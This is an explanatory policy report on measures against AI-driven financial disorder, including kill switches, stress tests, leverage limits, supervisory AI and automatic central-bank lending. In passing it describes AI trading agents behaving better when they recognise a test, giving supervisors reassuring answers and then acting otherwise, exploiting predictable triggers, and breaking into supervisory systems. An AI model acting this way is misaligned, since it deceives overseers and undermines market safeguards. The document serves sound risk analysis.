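### Stopping faulty AI across a whole market

A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone, regardless of who caused the fall. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets also need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a research question and did not propose a design. One version could block orders from every agent built on the faulty model while still letting other traders buy.

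Exchanges would then have to know which model was behind each order. EU rules require firms to record which algorithm made a trading decision, but that record would not show whether 300 firms' algorithms used the same language model. Orders from a rogue AI trading through a stolen account would probably be labelled wrongly anyway.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a faulty model threatens the market on one day in 1,000, and a detector catches 99 per cent of these days but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days it would raise about 11 alarms, 10 of them false. Each false alarm would remove working market makers and could itself frighten people. An attacker who gained control of the switch could also close markets without placing an order.

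Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims. A firm might reduce a trading agent's reward whenever its sales made a fall in prices worse. Lopez-Lira's language models followed their instructions even when they lost money by doing so, which is mild evidence that the idea could work. But a fund whose agent holds back in a crash will do worse than a rival whose agent sells, so firms would have little reason to adopt such an aim unless all firms had to.

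The aim would also be hard to define. An agent that loses reward for moving prices might learn to stop trading whenever markets are nervous, which would leave fewer buyers. If every agent had instructions to buy after a 5 per cent fall, a rogue AI would know when they would buy and could time its sales to match.

### Keeping a damaged bank's services running

Breeden also asked whether banks need better ways to recover from cyberattacks. Deposit insurance protects most customers if a bank runs out of money, but it does not help them if the bank cannot process payments. One option she raised was a system that lets one institution take over another's basic functions, such as Power Banking, a programme Ukraine launched in 2022. She also mentioned completely separate backup systems and the ability to rebuild core systems quickly from nothing.

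A second bank would need a recent copy of the first bank's balances to let the first bank's customers withdraw money. Sensitive data would then be in two places, and an attacker could target either bank. If the attacker had quietly altered the records a week earlier, the copy would contain the same errors, so banks would also need older copies that nobody can change. The arrangement would also fail if both banks depended on the same damaged supplier. It therefore needs careful design, but customers would have much less reason to panic if they could still buy food and pay rent.

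### Stress tests

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests in its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. It wanted firms to be ready for market shocks driven by AI, and accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. The Bank of England rejected that description in April but agreed that stress tests were valuable. It said it was analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and working on simulations of herding, which became Project Logos.

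Most of the tests that followed are about cyberattacks and computer failures. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that an industry group simulated the failure of a global cloud provider in October. The authorities scheduled a December exercise on how they would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once. The Bank's 2027 cyber and operational stress test will include a frontier AI scenario and examine how firms and the wider sector respond and restore services.

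Tests of AI trading are much less advanced. The Bank of England might be able to use its system-wide exploratory scenario for them. In this exercise, firms say how they would react to a shock and then learn what others would do. The current one covers private markets, meaning loans and investments not traded on an exchange. It includes a fall in AI companies' valuations, but this tests exposure to the AI industry rather than the behaviour of AI traders. The Bank is considering turmoil caused by AI as an option for the next exercise but has not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

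If people fill in the answers for their firms, such an exercise could miss the main risk. A risk manager might honestly say that the firm would hold its bonds, even though the firm's AI agent would sell them in seconds. The Bank would need to put the agents themselves through the scenario, though an agent that recognised the test might behave better than usual. A test also produces a detailed list of each firm's weaknesses, which would be very useful to an attacker.

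### Limits on borrowing

Limits on leverage work regardless of what causes a market to fall, including a false headline. US rules already stop brokers from lending investors more than half the price of most shares they buy, and banks must hold a minimum amount of capital relative to their size. Hedge funds can borrow much more against government bonds. If a lender advances $98 for every $100 of bonds, a fund can hold bonds worth up to 50 times its own money. A rule that capped the loan at $95 would reduce this to 20 times.

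The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that if hedge funds sold assets in a severe shock, the stress could spread to the banks that lend to them. In 2025, the Bank had sought views on setting a minimum deduction from the value of UK government bonds when they are used as collateral for loans.

Tighter limits on leverage have drawbacks. Hedge funds use borrowed money to buy slightly underpriced bonds, which helps keep prices consistent and makes it easier for governments to borrow. A limit can also force a fund that reaches it to sell assets. A fund at a leverage ceiling of 5 must act after any fall in the value of its assets, whereas a fund with leverage of 4 could lose 6.25 per cent of its assets before reaching the ceiling. Supervisors could therefore require funds to stay below the ceiling in good times and let them rise towards it in bad ones.

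This is probably the best protection against a market disruption becoming a financial crisis, because it doesn't depend on detecting the AI.

### Oversight of technology suppliers

The UK can designate a technology company as a critical third party, which brings its services to financial firms under regulators' oversight. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In April the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable" (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

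The UK government designated parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties in July. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly, but financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. In November the government added five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

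Oversight should make failures at these companies rarer and recovery faster. It does not reduce the number of firms that depend on each company, and may increase it if banks treat designation as an endorsement. Checking that a data centre keeps running also reveals little about whether an AI model in it has an unintended aim. The Bank has said that a provider of AI services could qualify for designation if its failure would threaten financial stability.

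### Authorities with their own AI

Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to run their own AI and connect it directly to the systems of the firms they supervise. An authority's AI could ask each bank's AI what it would do if government bonds fell by 3 per cent, add up the planned sales and ask again with the new total. If the answers pointed to a run, officials could prepare before it happened. The system would do in minutes what takes many months in the Bank of England's system-wide exercises.

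The Bank already uses AI for some forecasting and is exploring language models for supervisors, but these uses are far from a live network. A bank's AI might also give a reassuring answer and then do something else. If the authority and the banks used the same underlying model, the authority's system could miss the same warning signs as the banks' systems.

The greatest danger of giving a supervisor a live view of every large firm is that the data could be stolen. It would show who must sell and at what price, which is what Hall's flow-analysis trader would want to know. Thieves have already stolen unpublished company results from the SEC's filing system. An AI that broke into a live supervisory system would get much more valuable information and could use it the same day.

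A connection that lets the authority send instructions would be even riskier, because an intruder could send false ones to every bank. The authority could reduce the danger by asking banks questions instead of collecting their full records, deleting the answers quickly, and giving the system no power to issue instructions. But enough answers would still reveal most of a bank's position.

### Lending that starts automatically

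Danielsson and Uthemann also suggest that central banks prepare loans that start automatically when markets reach a set level of stress. An AI that is sure the money will arrive in time has less reason to run. Central banks already have standing lending facilities for banks, and since January 2025 the Bank of England has had one for pension funds and insurers. Officials decide when to activate the Bank of England's facility, so an AI can't be sure the loans will be available.

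A fixed trigger would be fast and predictable, but traders could exploit it. Suppose the loans start when borrowing costs in the market rise 2 percentage points above normal, and the central bank charges 1 point above normal. A bank that borrows $10 billion for a week would save about $1.9 million, so it might spend up to that much to push the market over the trigger. A rogue AI in the bank's trading department could discover this strategy without anyone suggesting it.

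Charging more for the loans would reduce the incentive, but would also make them less reassuring. Cheap, certain loans might also encourage firms to borrow more in good times. A computer that lends within seconds has little time to check whether a bank is bankrupt or only short of cash. Checking each firm's collateral in advance and setting a maximum loan would help the central bank with all of these problems, but would exclude firms that had not prepared.

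### Why monitoring has a limit

Many of these proposals involve monitoring AI agents and intervening when something goes wrong. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, no policy of this kind can reduce the risk of an irreversible event affecting the whole system. The chance that one eventually happens depends only on the underlying rate at which such events occur.

For example, if an irreversible event occurs at a constant average rate of h per year, the chance of at least one in T years is

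1 − e^(−h × T)

If an event occurs once every 50 years on average, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18 per cent. Halving the rate, perhaps by removing agents' access to payment systems, reduces that chance to 9.5 per cent. Better monitoring does not change this chance, because it does not affect the rate.

The result assumes that nobody can intercept the irreversible act once the agents are running. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, so its relevance to finance depends on whether the assumption is true there. It is fairly realistic for a leaked document, which nobody can make secret again. It is less realistic for a large payment, which a bank can hold for an hour, or for a share trade, which exchanges can sometimes cancel. If checks intercepted 80 per cent of irreversible acts, the ten-year chance in the example would fall from 18 to about 4 per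 cent.

Nagaraj and Lee would probably count a compulsory delay as prevention, because it is in place before the agent acts. If so, the disagreement is partly about definitions, but their practical advice is still useful. A firm that relies on detection has to improve its detectors whenever AI improves. It can avoid this by never giving an agent the ability to make payments, provided that the agent can't get that ability some other way.

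Their main policy conclusion is that authorities should limit firms' shared dependence on any single AI model before a failure occurs. In their earlier illustration, a shared fault occurs in 3 per cent of periods. If firms were split evenly between four models with independent faults, at least one model would fail in about 11 per cent of periods, but a failure would usually affect only a quarter of the firms. All four would fail together less than once in a million periods.

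A widely used model is also a more attractive target. If it costs an attacker $1 million to find a flaw that yields $5,000 per firm, the attack loses money against 100 firms but makes $4 million against 1,000. Individual firms have too little reason to prevent this, which is a good argument for regulation. A bank acting alone would be sensible to refuse to spend $1 million on a safeguard that saves it $600,000, even if the safeguard would save other banks another $2 million.

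The benefit of limiting each model's market share is less clear. Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different companies made correlated trading decisions, so four models might behave more like one or two. Using more providers also made almost no difference to market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation. A limit would force some firms to use a worse model, and regulators would have to find out which models firms were using, including those hidden in suppliers' products. Requiring firms to be able to switch models might be a more practical first step.

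### Measures against each route

The table rates the measures against the four routes by which an AI could cause disorder. "Untested" means that a measure exists but does not appear to have been tested in a major failure. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above. None of the measures was designed mainly to deal with false or leaked information, although trading halts give people time to deny a report, and automatic loans could help a sound bank survive its effects.

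| Measure | Status | Harmful trading by an AI | False or leaked information | Attacks on financial systems | Similar AIs acting together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halts and price bands | In force | Helps | Helps a little | – | Helps |
| Leverage limits for banks and share investors | In force | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Helps |
| Tighter leverage limits in bond markets | Proposed | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Helps |
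| Oversight of critical suppliers | Untested | – | – | Helps | Helps a little |
| AI scenarios in cyber stress tests | Proposed, due in 2027 | – | – | Helps | – |
| Stress tests of AI trading | Proposed | Helps a little | – | – | Helps |
| Market-wide kill switch for faulty AI | Proposed | Helps a little | – | – | Helps |
| Public aims in agents' objectives | Proposed | Helps a little | – | – | Helps a little |
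| One bank taking over another's basic functions | Proposed | – | – | Helps | – |
| Authorities' AI linked to firms' systems | Proposed | Helps a little | – | Helps a little | Helps |
| Automatic central bank lending | Proposed | Helps a little | Helps | Helps a little | Helps |
| Limits on dependence on one model | Proposed | – | – | Helps a little | Helps a little |
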